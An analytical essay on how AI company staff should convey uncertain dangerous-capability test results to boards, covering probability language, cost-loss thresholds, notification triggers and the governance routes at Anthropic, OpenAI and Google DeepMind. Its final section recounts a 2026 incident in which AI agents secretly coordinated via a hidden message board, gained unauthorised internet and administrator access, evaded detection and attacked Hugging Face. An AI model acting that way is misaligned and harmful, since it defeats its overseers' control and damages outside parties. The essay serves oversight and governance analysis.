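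People agree more on the meaning of some phrases than on "serious possibility". When the CIA surveyed analysts and policy officers about common expressions, both groups most often put "almost certainly" at 90%, and more than nine in ten respondents broadly agreed. They agreed less on "may". But these respondents read and wrote intelligence reports for a living, while directors of an AI company have had no reason to develop a shared vocabulary with its testers.

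Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how ordinary readers understand the IPCC's probability words. They gave 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered, and asked what probability the writers had in mind. One group had no guidance. Another could click a button to open the IPCC's table of what the words mean. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one.

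When the sentences gave no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the range the IPCC intended, compared with 41% when they did. Having the table a click away helped only slightly. The errors were consistently towards the middle of the scale. The median reader who saw only words put "very unlikely" at 33%, when the IPCC means less than 10%, and a quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Numbers in the text lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, which is still too high. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a second negative, which may have confused some people, though the researchers found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term.

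*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same pattern in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people understood the IPCC's statements as less extreme than the writers intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Putting numbers beside the words roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Even with the numbers, fewer than half the estimates fell inside the intended range for any of the four terms tested.

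The IPCC's scale is partly at fault. Ho and colleagues asked Americans what the scale's words meant to them in everyday use and redrew the ranges to match. By one of their methods, "likely" came out at 45–65%. When they applied the new ranges to answers from British and Australian readers, 40–50% of the estimates fell in the right range, compared with about a quarter under the IPCC's definitions. A company could adopt these ranges, but most readers would still misunderstand the words about half the time, and writing the number each time is simpler.

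Directors may misread both warnings and reassurances if they interpret probability words as closer to 50% than staff intend. A director may hear "very likely" as a little better than even and underestimate a well-supported danger. The same director may hear "very unlikely" as one chance in three and think that staff are alarmed when they meant to reassure. None of these experiments used company directors, who may handle probabilities better than the average volunteer, but the officials who misread Kent's estimate were not average readers either.

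### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Staff may still prefer a firm statement because they fear that a range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement in words that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, a numerical range makes people less sure of the number, as it should, without making them distrust whoever gave it.

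The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a harder test, with figures that people were anxious about. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure and had no effect on trust in its source. In further studies, saying that a number was uncertain without saying how uncertain could damage trust in both. Staff may therefore lose more trust by writing "these results are subject to considerable uncertainty" than by writing "between 31% and 83%".

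These participants were judging strangers' statistics and faced no consequences for guessing wrong. A director deciding whether to postpone a profitable release has reasons to seize on any doubt, and nobody seems to have tested that situation. There is better evidence on whether probabilities improve decisions. In experiments that Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if they froze. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the forecast temperature. They also kept responding sensibly when forecasts were less accurate, whereas the others became reluctant to act. Advice alone ("salt the roads") didn't improve decisions, but advice together with the probability worked best, which is a reason for staff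 to give the board both.

### Three doubts that sound like one

"The result is uncertain" can refer to noise in the test, doubt about what the test measures, or doubt about what people would do with the ability. Directors who hear only that will probably ask for more testing, which reduces noise but may do nothing to resolve the other two doubts, and those matter more. Budescu and colleagues recommend naming each source of uncertainty and explaining the extent to which more research could reduce it.

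Suppose the invented company's testers, with three weeks left before release, estimate the work as follows.

| Doubt | What would reduce it | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ten exercises might give a different score | 30 more exercises | Three weeks | The whole team's time until release |
| Successes may come from leaked answers, and failures from missing tools | Reading all ten records, searching for published solutions and rerunning the failures | Two days | Two testers |
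| The practice network had no defenders | New exercises against a working security team | Two weeks | Outside specialists and a new test range |
| Nobody knows how much the model would help criminals | An uplift study | Several months | Many paid participants and a postponed release, if the board wants the answer first |
| Nobody knows what criminals would choose to do | Limited access at first, with monitoring | After release | Lost sales |

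The two-day check comes first. After that, the company has to choose between spending three weeks repeating the original exercises and building defended ones, because the team can't do both. Repeating the exercises would narrow the range around a score that still didn't measure performance on networks with defenders. This problem is easy to overlook. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from misunderstanding what they are studying. A team can calculate noise from the score alone, but it has no formula for the uncertainty that comes from building the wrong test.

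The last row of the table, criminals' use of an unreleased model, differs from the others because it depends on decisions that people may not have made yet. Kent illustrated the difference with a newly discovered airfield. Aerial photographs showed that it was there. Somebody knew its military purpose, and an analyst could infer it from the aircraft parked there. But perhaps nobody knew whether its owners would lengthen the runways, since they might not have decided. No test can settle by the release date how criminals will use the model, but the company can influence the outcome by deciding who gets access.

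### What a 73% chance means

Directors will want to know how sure the testers are that the model really is above the threshold of half. A simple calculation answers a narrow version of this. Assume that before the test every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, which statisticians call a flat prior. A model with success rate p produces six successes and four failures with a probability proportional to p⁶(1−p)⁴. The probability that p exceeds one half is the share of the area under this curve that lies above one half:

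P(p > ½) = ∫ from ½ to 1 of p⁶(1−p)⁴ dp ÷ ∫ from 0 to 1 of p⁶(1−p)⁴ dp = 1,486 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.73

The answer, 73%, equals the chance of getting six or fewer heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin, so a sceptical director can check it easily. It counts as "likely" on both the ODNI and the IPCC scales.

With only ten exercises, the figure depends heavily on what the testers believed beforehand, and the flat prior is an assumption chosen for convenience. The model's predecessor completed only one exercise in ten, so the testers might reasonably have expected a low score. If they gave that expectation the weight of two extra failures, the probability would fall to exactly 50%. If they had instead expected a large improvement and given that expectation the weight of two extra successes, it would rise to 87%.

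The probability depends even more on whether the test was sound. If discounting leaked answers lowers the score to four out of eight, the probability is 50%. If supplying a missing tool raises the score to eight out of ten, the probability is 97%. Three more weeks of exercises, which is all the company has time for, would raise the probability only to about 89% at the same success rate, so the two-day check could change it more.

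The 73% is only the chance that the model's underlying success rate exceeds one half. It is not the chance that the model is dangerous or could break into a real company, and the other 27% is not the chance that the board can ignore the matter. The company wrote its threshold in terms of the score, and the model has passed it. Uncertainty about the underlying rate is no reason to suspend the rule, especially since a model that succeeds 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that succeeds 51%.

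Staff could tell the directors, "The model completed six of ten practice break-ins, which is above the 50% at which our rules require stronger safeguards. If the exercises were a fair test, it is likely (about a 70% chance) that the model would complete more than half of a larger set." The figure is rounded from 73% because the prior is too imprecise to justify the difference. ODNI's rule is to state confidence in a separate sentence, so the next one would be, "We have low confidence that the exercises were a fair test, because we have not yet checked whether the model had seen the answers, and we will know in two days." Staff should then add that they have not tried the model against a defended network and don't know how much it would help criminals. Otherwise, a director could reasonably take the 70% as the risk of an attack.

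### Numbers that rest on judgement alone

The 73% comes from a test, but for many of the questions a board cares about most, the only available number is somebody's opinion. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the technique of training AI from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described the numbers as a way of stating his beliefs and the rough size of the problem, and said no model produced them.

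Forbes Australia reported that in November Christiano told an audience in Toronto he saw "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. That phrase doesn't show whether his estimate had gone up since September. A 15% chance of something that could kill most people is a high risk by any ordinary standard, so he may not have changed his mind. But an intelligence analyst who followed ODNI's scale would have to call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely". A director who heard only "high risk" might imagine 60%, and one who heard only "very unlikely" might stop listening. The number is the only version that both would understand in the same way.

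Numbers also let readers check what a forecast implies. A constant risk of 4% a year would total about 11.5% over three years. Christiano's figure is 15%, which implies that he expects the risk to rise to nearly 6% a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely. Someone who disagrees can ask why. Over many forecasts, readers can also check how accurate the forecaster has been. ODNI gives this as a reason for precise language, since readers can judge accuracy only if the meaning was clear. Ho and colleagues note that a number may expose its author to more blame than a phrase would. That may partly explain why people resist using numbers, but it isn't a reason to avoid them.

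A better argument against numerical odds is that a figure such as 15% looks like a measurement, and people will repeat it without the footnote that explains it. A colleague of Kent's accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent had already abandoned his first scale, which had 11 grades, because the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions, and settled on five. For some questions he thought even five were too many. If analysts could say only that an event was neither certain nor impossible, he wanted them to call it "possible", without an adjective or odds. This would alert readers to make contingency plans, provided that analysts hadn't already overused the word on trivial matters.

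A single event can't show that an estimate of 15% was wrong, either. If no catastrophe happens in three years, both Christiano and someone who said 1% can claim to have been right. Judgement-based numbers also become less useful when people multiply them. Suppose a harm requires five things to go wrong, and staff can say only that each has a chance of between 50% and 90% once the previous ones have happened. The chance of all five is then anywhere from 3% to 59%. An executive who puts 70% at every step will get 17%, which looks like the result of an analysis but leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty.

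On balance, staff should give the board numbers, because directors will otherwise silently supply their own. To avoid false precision, staff should give a range and say where it came from, rather than go back to words like "serious possibility", which are less precise but no more honest. They should keep judgements separate and not multiply them into one probability of disaster. Where nobody can defend even a wide range, Kent's "possible", with no modifier, is the better choice.

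Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that everyone write down an estimate before the discussion begins, because people in a group tend to converge on whatever view someone states first and then become too sure of it. Suppose the invented company asks its five testers how likely the model is to complete an intrusion against a working security team, and they write 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%. An average of 34% would hide the disagreement. The board should hear that the estimates run from 10% to 70%, that the middle one is 30%, and that nobody has run the test. A director can then ask the tester who wrote 70% what the others have missed.

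## When the board should be told

The hypothetical company could wait to tell its directors until somebody has tested the model against a working security team, but that would take two of the three weeks left before release. Whether the delay matters depends on what the directors would do with the news. Informing the board, convening it and holding back the model are separate decisions. People who treat them as one decision won't send a one-page note until they have enough evidence to justify postponing the release.

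### Three decisions with different costs

To inform the board, someone writes a page and each director spends ten minutes reading it, so the company loses very little if the danger turns out to be nothing. Convening the directors, or only the risk committee, takes people away from other work at short notice, and staff have to prepare for the meeting. Holding back a model loses the company sales and perhaps a lead over competitors, and delays whatever good the model would have done.

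A hold can be partial. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development itself infeasible and undesirable. Pausing general release keeps a model away from most customers, but it does not protect against theft or a model that misbehaves inside the company.

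### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a precaution is worth its price. Suppose that acting costs C and would avert a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Anyone who acts pays C whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't act loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

C < pL, which is the same as p > C/L

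Suppose a risk committee call costs the invented company $50,000 in directors' and staff time, a two-week hold costs it $20 million in lost sales, and either might avert a wave of ransomware attacks costing $500 million. The call is justified if the chance of the attacks is above $50,000 ÷ $500 million, or 0.01%. The hold is justified if the chance is above $20 million ÷ $500 million, or 4%. A 1% chance would therefore justify the call but not the hold.

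The probability in the rule is the chance of the harm, so staff can't use the 70% from the test. L is only the loss that acting would avert. Two weeks' delay averts almost nothing if nobody uses the time to test or strengthen the safeguards. A call also averts nothing unless the directors then do something useful. If they would prevent the harm in one real case out of ten, the call averts $50 million on average and its line rises to 0.1%, which is still far below 4%.

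A company that follows the rule will often look foolish afterwards. If it held back models whenever the probability was exactly 4%, 24 out of 25 holds would prove unnecessary. Roulston and Smith make the same point about the boy who cried wolf in a paper on weather warnings. By their analysis, the boy should have raised the alarm even when he thought the chance of a wolf was only 10%, although as many as 90% of his alarms might then have been false. The villagers stopped responding to him at a false alarm rate of about 67%.

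### Three objections to the rule

The cost-loss rule treats every loss as a sum of money that somebody can eventually repay, but some losses, such as mass deaths or the theft of a model, can't be undone. Raising L without limit to reflect this would lower the line to zero, and the company could never release anything. Some other industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to avoid. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A board could likewise set an absolute limit and use the cost-loss rule only for dangers below it. Irreversibility is also a reason to accept a short delay, because the company can still release the model two weeks later but can't take back a stolen one.

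Another objection is that nobody knows p, the chance of harm. This is a serious problem for the hold. If honest estimates run from 1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the 4% line. But even 1% is at least a hundred times the line for the call, so staff can arrange the meeting without agreeing on the number. The rule is most useful for showing which decisions depend on the disputed estimate.

The last objection is that the company may count only its own losses. It bears the whole $20 million cost of a hold, while most of the $500 million would fall on hospitals, firms and others whose networks the criminals attacked. If the company counted only the $100 million it expected to lose through lawsuits and departing customers, the probability needed to justify a hold would rise from 4% to 20%. Directors could not detect this omission from the arithmetic, so staff should state whose losses they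 have counted, and directors should insist on seeing the total.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The 4% line is a kind of risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares such limits with capability thresholds, which AI companies were already using. In US aviation, where the evidence is good, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI company might limit how many percentage points its model may add to the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage.

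Risk thresholds concern the harm itself, and companies can use the same units for different dangers. A capability threshold might restrict a harmless ability, or unintentionally be much stricter for biology than for hacking. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But there is little data on past AI harms, so estimates depend on modelling and opinion. A strict limit also gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that estimate easy to defend.

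Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company should first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because capability tests are more dependable than risk estimates. They add that crossing a risk threshold need not stop a release automatically but could oblige the company to notify the board, which might then have a veto.

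In the invented company, experts might judge that, without stronger safeguards, a model able to complete half the exercises would raise the chance of the $500 million harm to about 4%. That would be a good reason to set the capability threshold at half, but the same reasoning would set the threshold for a committee call at a much lower score. A company with only one threshold has usually chosen it for decisions about safeguards or release, so it is too high for deciding when to first tell directors.

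### What should set off a notification

Nobody can determine a probability of 0.01% from a test result, so the trigger for notifying the board has to be an event that staff can recognise when it happens. A crossed threshold is the obvious choice, but it comes late.

| Trigger | What it would look like in the invented company |
|---|---|
| The model crosses a capability threshold | It completes at least half the exercises |
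| It enters a safety margin below the threshold | It completes three or four out of ten |
| It improves more than forecast | The testers predicted two or three successes and saw six |
| Testers can no longer rule the ability out | They cannot show that the model would fail against a defended network |
| It behaves unexpectedly | It tries to reach a machine outside the test range |
| Experts disagree | Their estimates of success against defenders run from 10% to 70% |

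A margin helps because a test of ten exercises can understate a model's ability. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% will score four or less about 38% of the time, so a trigger at five would often miss it. If the company notifies the board at three, the chance of missing such a model falls to about 5%. A model with a true success rate of 10%, the predecessor's score, would set off this lower trigger about 7% of the time. That false-alarm rate is tolerable if the board only receives a one-page note, but it would be too high if each alarm led to a $20 million hold.

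Choosing the margin is harder when the threshold isn't a test score. Anthropic's first safety policy required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next threshold, but the company dropped that requirement in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

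For the forecast trigger, testers have to write down what they expect before they run the test. Otherwise, they may decide afterwards that they had expected the result. This trigger is especially useful to non-technical directors, who may not know what a score of six means but can understand that the people who built the test expected two or three. A company can also conclude from a forecast that it has passed a threshold before any single model has. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company had written a day earlier that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but a board that waited for a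 model to fail a test would have heard only the second.

Unexpected behaviour needs its own trigger because it may not appear in any score. The outage at OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in would have been an example. Disagreement is the easiest trigger to suppress because a team can average its estimates or persuade the dissenter to agree before it reports. One tester's dissent is enough reason to inform the risk committee if the tester can point to evidence, even though it is a weak reason to postpone a release.

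### Acting without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the third of the AI Safety Levels it then used. All its earlier models had needed only ASL-2. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Claude Opus 4 might have been able to do this, but Anthropic had not established that it could.

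Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the weapons-related proxy tasks. Some outside testers said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Sonnet 3.7 had already shown some improvement on the biological tasks, so the company had begun preparing stronger safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them. Anthropic also noted that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer the closer the model is to it, so a company that insists on certainty will wait longest when the danger is most plausible.

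Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy in force at the time, required testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even when used by attackers who had bypassed its refusals or stolen it. If testers couldn't show this, the company would treat the model as though it had reached the threshold.

The new safeguards included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of dangerous requests and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. In February 2026, the company wrote that it had introduced the safeguards at a reasonable cost. The cost-loss rule helps explain why acting without proof made sense. The company could still sell the model, so C was much smaller than it would have been for a hold, and a lower probability of harm was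 enough to justify the safeguards. The case is weaker evidence that a company would act as readily if the precaution meant giving up a release.

### The same problem under the current policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because unclear results had become common. Its post explaining the change described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Longer studies did not settle the matter because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company said it had taken a precautionary approach in such cases and introduced the relevant safeguards. That month it also judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated research, but said it was becoming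 harder and more subjective to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is easier to judge than whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has no general rule that the company must treat a model as having crossed a threshold when testers can't show otherwise. Instead, the company publishes a report every three to six months that sets out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The company also promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better. The earlier policies also committed it to pausing if adequate safeguards weren't ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the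 AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now commits to delay in more limited circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing, though it can still pause at any time and has since done so.

The reports give directors a fuller argument than the old rule did, and they can address evidence that a rule would miss. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a report before the board receives it. The board must give its own approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. The policy requires extra analyses between reports, for example when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Thirty days is too long for a company that plans to release its model in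 three weeks. The policy's four thresholds also leave out cyberattacks, so a result like the invented one would need a trigger from another document. A board that wants to hear about unclear results early should write the old presumption into its own notification triggers, even if the company no longer applies it to safeguards.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Low triggers produce many false alarms, and the usual objection is that directors will learn to ignore warnings. Research on tornado warnings provides some evidence that this happens. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the proportion of warnings that proved false. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between places,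 tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. The study was observational, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways it didn't account for. Still, the effect is large enough to count as a drawback of low triggers.

This doesn't mean forecasters should warn less often. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the amount of advance notice had effects of about the same size, so the weather service could not expect to save lives simply by trading one for the other. Staff deciding whether to tell a board should likewise include lost credibility in C, but not assume that it outweighs everything else.

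In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) reused the road-salting task from their 2012 experiments and varied how often the advice to salt was a false alarm. With 354 participants, they found a moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. People who had received many false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to either, but giving people the probability of freezing improved both.

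A company that raised its notification trigger slightly would probably gain little credibility, and it would miss more real dangers. It would do better to keep the trigger low and state the probability in the note. If directors read "there is about a 2% chance of serious harm" and no harm occurs, they have not received a false alarm, because they had no reason to think harm was likely. If the note was headed "critical danger", they could more reasonably call it a false alarm.

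Neither study involved directors, who may hear a few such warnings a year and can question the people who send them. A false alarm also has different effects, since a tornado warning sends people to shelter while a note only takes up directors' attention. One averted loss of $500 million would pay for 10,000 committee calls, but no committee would still be listening by the thousandth. Suppose each unnecessary call made directors one percentage point less likely to act on a real warning, and there was a 5% chance that a real $500 million danger would arise while they still remembered the call. The lost credibility would cost 0.01 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $250,000. Adding this to the $50,000 for the call itself would raise the line from 0.01% to 0.06%. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 60 before the call needed as much evidence as the hold.

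### Who hears what about the invented result

The model in our invented example has crossed the capability threshold, which is reason enough to tell the board, even without an estimate of harm. The company plans to release the model in three weeks, so the timetable could be as follows, counting from the day the testers recorded the score.

| When | Who hears | What they hear or decide |
|---|---|---|
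| Within 24 hours | The chief executive and the chair of the risk committee, in the same note | The model completed six of ten exercises and the threshold is half; no incident has occurred; nobody has yet checked for leaked answers or missing tools |
| Day 3 | The risk committee, on a call; the other directors, in a one-page note | The result of the two-day check, the range of the testers' estimates, and which safeguards nobody has yet tested |
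| Day 17 | The risk committee | The results against a working security team and of attempts to get past the safeguards; the committee decides whether to hold the release |
| Day 21 | The full board | The model is released, released to a limited group or held, and the reasons |

Staff send the first note before the two-day check because the check might run long and an early note gives the chair time to arrange the call. The call should take place even if leaked answers bring the score down to four out of eight, because that is still half and the testers would be no closer to ruling out the ability. If the check finds a missing tool and the score rises to eight out of ten, the call becomes more urgent, but the committee still needs to know whether the safeguards work.

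On day 3, the committee should decide what will happen if the work is late. It does not need to order a hold yet, because the release is still 18 days away and the estimates fall on both sides of the 4% threshold. The company's own rule requires stronger safeguards for a model above the threshold, so the model should stay unreleased on day 21 unless skilled testers have tried to get past those safeguards and the committee has seen the results. Without that default, the model could be released before testing is finished.

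The testers should override the timetable in one case, when the model reaches, or tries to reach, any machine outside the test range. They should stop the runs and telephone the chief executive and the committee chair within an hour, without waiting to find out whether it was a network fault. Legal deadlines for telling regulators may start at the same moment, and the company can correct a false alarm the next morning.

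## How results reach the board in AI companies

In the invented company, the chair of the risk committee gets the testers' first note at the same time as the chief executive. Under the leading AI companies' published rules, a result passes through more people before it reaches a director, and any of them may decide not to pass it on.

### The written routes

At OpenAI, a worrying result goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's executives then decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. "Oversees" could mean that the committee reviews each decision beforehand or that it reads a summary months later. If a release is three weeks away, such a summary would come too late for the directors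 to intervene.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sets out how the company complies with Californian and European AI law. Under its internal plan for safety incidents, staff judge how severe an incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams". Employees can report an incident themselves, but the framework does not require anyone to tell a director. It mentions the Safety and Security Committee only as a body that sees material changes to the framework. For the purposes of European law, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the risks, so two sets of directors may need to hear about the same result.

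The newer framework refers readers to the older one for more detail on release decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the older framework predates the company's current structure and omits the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI's internal procedures may be clearer, but an employee who relied on the published ones would have trouble working out which directors to tell and when.

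When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, its newer framework requires staff to document why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. Directors who had this document would know what to ask about three months later, but the framework doesn't require anyone to send it to them.

At Anthropic, the decision belongs to the chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy. As described earlier, they normally approve a risk report before the board receives it, and the board must approve it only in one unusual case. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Under the safety policy in force in May 2025, when the company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, the two officers had to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to deploy a model, and give them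 the report behind it, before going ahead. The Trust influences a release indirectly, since its main power is to choose the directors. That power is useful if a board keeps ignoring warnings, but it is too slow to affect a launch in three weeks.

Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, and its reporting route has ended further below the board. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* assigned internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to review response plans, and gave no role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google has since revised the framework. Alphabet's directors have the same general authority over management as other companies' directors, but they also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud business, which limits the time they can give to a test result.

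The hypothetical result, six intrusion exercises out of ten, would therefore be handled differently at each company. At OpenAI, it would go to the advisory group and then to executives whose decision a board committee oversees. At Anthropic, something outside the main safety policy would have to trigger a report to the board. At Google DeepMind, under the 2025 rules, it could be reviewed thoroughly without any of Alphabet's directors hearing of it.

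### How OpenAI's board got a veto

OpenAI has not always told its directors about releases, let alone test results. Helen Toner, who was a director when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that the directors learned about the launch on Twitter. Toner was in dispute with the people she was describing, having voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and left the board when he returned days later. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, responded that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for Altman's removal. That finding does not address what the directors knew about ChatGPT.

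OpenAI may not have intended to hide anything. It introduced ChatGPT as a research preview, and developers already had access to similar models. Staff who considered it a minor launch would have had little reason to brief the board. In that case, a rule to report "important" releases would not have helped, because the people applying it didn't foresee how important this one would be.

By September 2024, the arrangements were much more formal. OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. It said the committee would keep receiving regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on post-release monitoring. The committee would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, and the full board would get periodic briefings.

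The strongest powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee come from the company's restructuring in October 2025. A nonprofit foundation now controls a public benefit corporation, which builds and sells the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for commitments. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require the corporation to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

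Fortune (2025) described the committee as a panel of four led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Its remit is broad for four part-time directors. Kolter said its concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include weapons of mass destruction and chatbots that damage people's mental health.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had also asked many times for information or more data before its final review, that some of those requests had caused delays, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain welcomes this testimony but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened. The requests for data may be more encouraging than the formal requests for delay, since they suggest that directors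 are looking for gaps in the evidence and not only at the conclusion.

The group is more worried about the committee's independence and resources. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. In early September, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the corporation's board, and by the group's count six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Directors who attend the corporation's meetings may hear about problems sooner, but the overlap also means that most of the people who would have to overrule the corporation help to run it.

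The OpenAI Foundation also put Paul Christiano on the committee when he joined the nonprofit's board that month. He attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer, which seems to fulfil a commitment to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. With Kolter and Christiano, the committee has at least two members who can judge a technical argument themselves. Few boards have even one, so if a result reaches the directors, OpenAI's staff should find it easier to explain than staff at most companies would.

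### The Hugging Face calendar

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, is the best public record of how a warning travels inside an AI company. It shows that some of OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than a month before its models caused an outage in early July. The timeline that CSIS relayed suggested that OpenAI first noticed a problem when that outage occurred.

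The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks using software tools. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave notes for one another on a shared internal service.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for one another | No sign in OpenAI's account that anyone noticed |
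| About May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Probed the research network during a cybersecurity evaluation | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline |
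| July 5–6 | | Staff closed the routes they had found; the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and did not grasp what the communication meant |
| July 7 | | Staff resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8–13 | Built a new message board, returned to the internet and broke into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack by an unknown party |
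| July 19 | | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected the activity with the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed the incident |

OpenAI detected the suspicious activity 54 days after the late-May observation and 22 days after the June 27 alert. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

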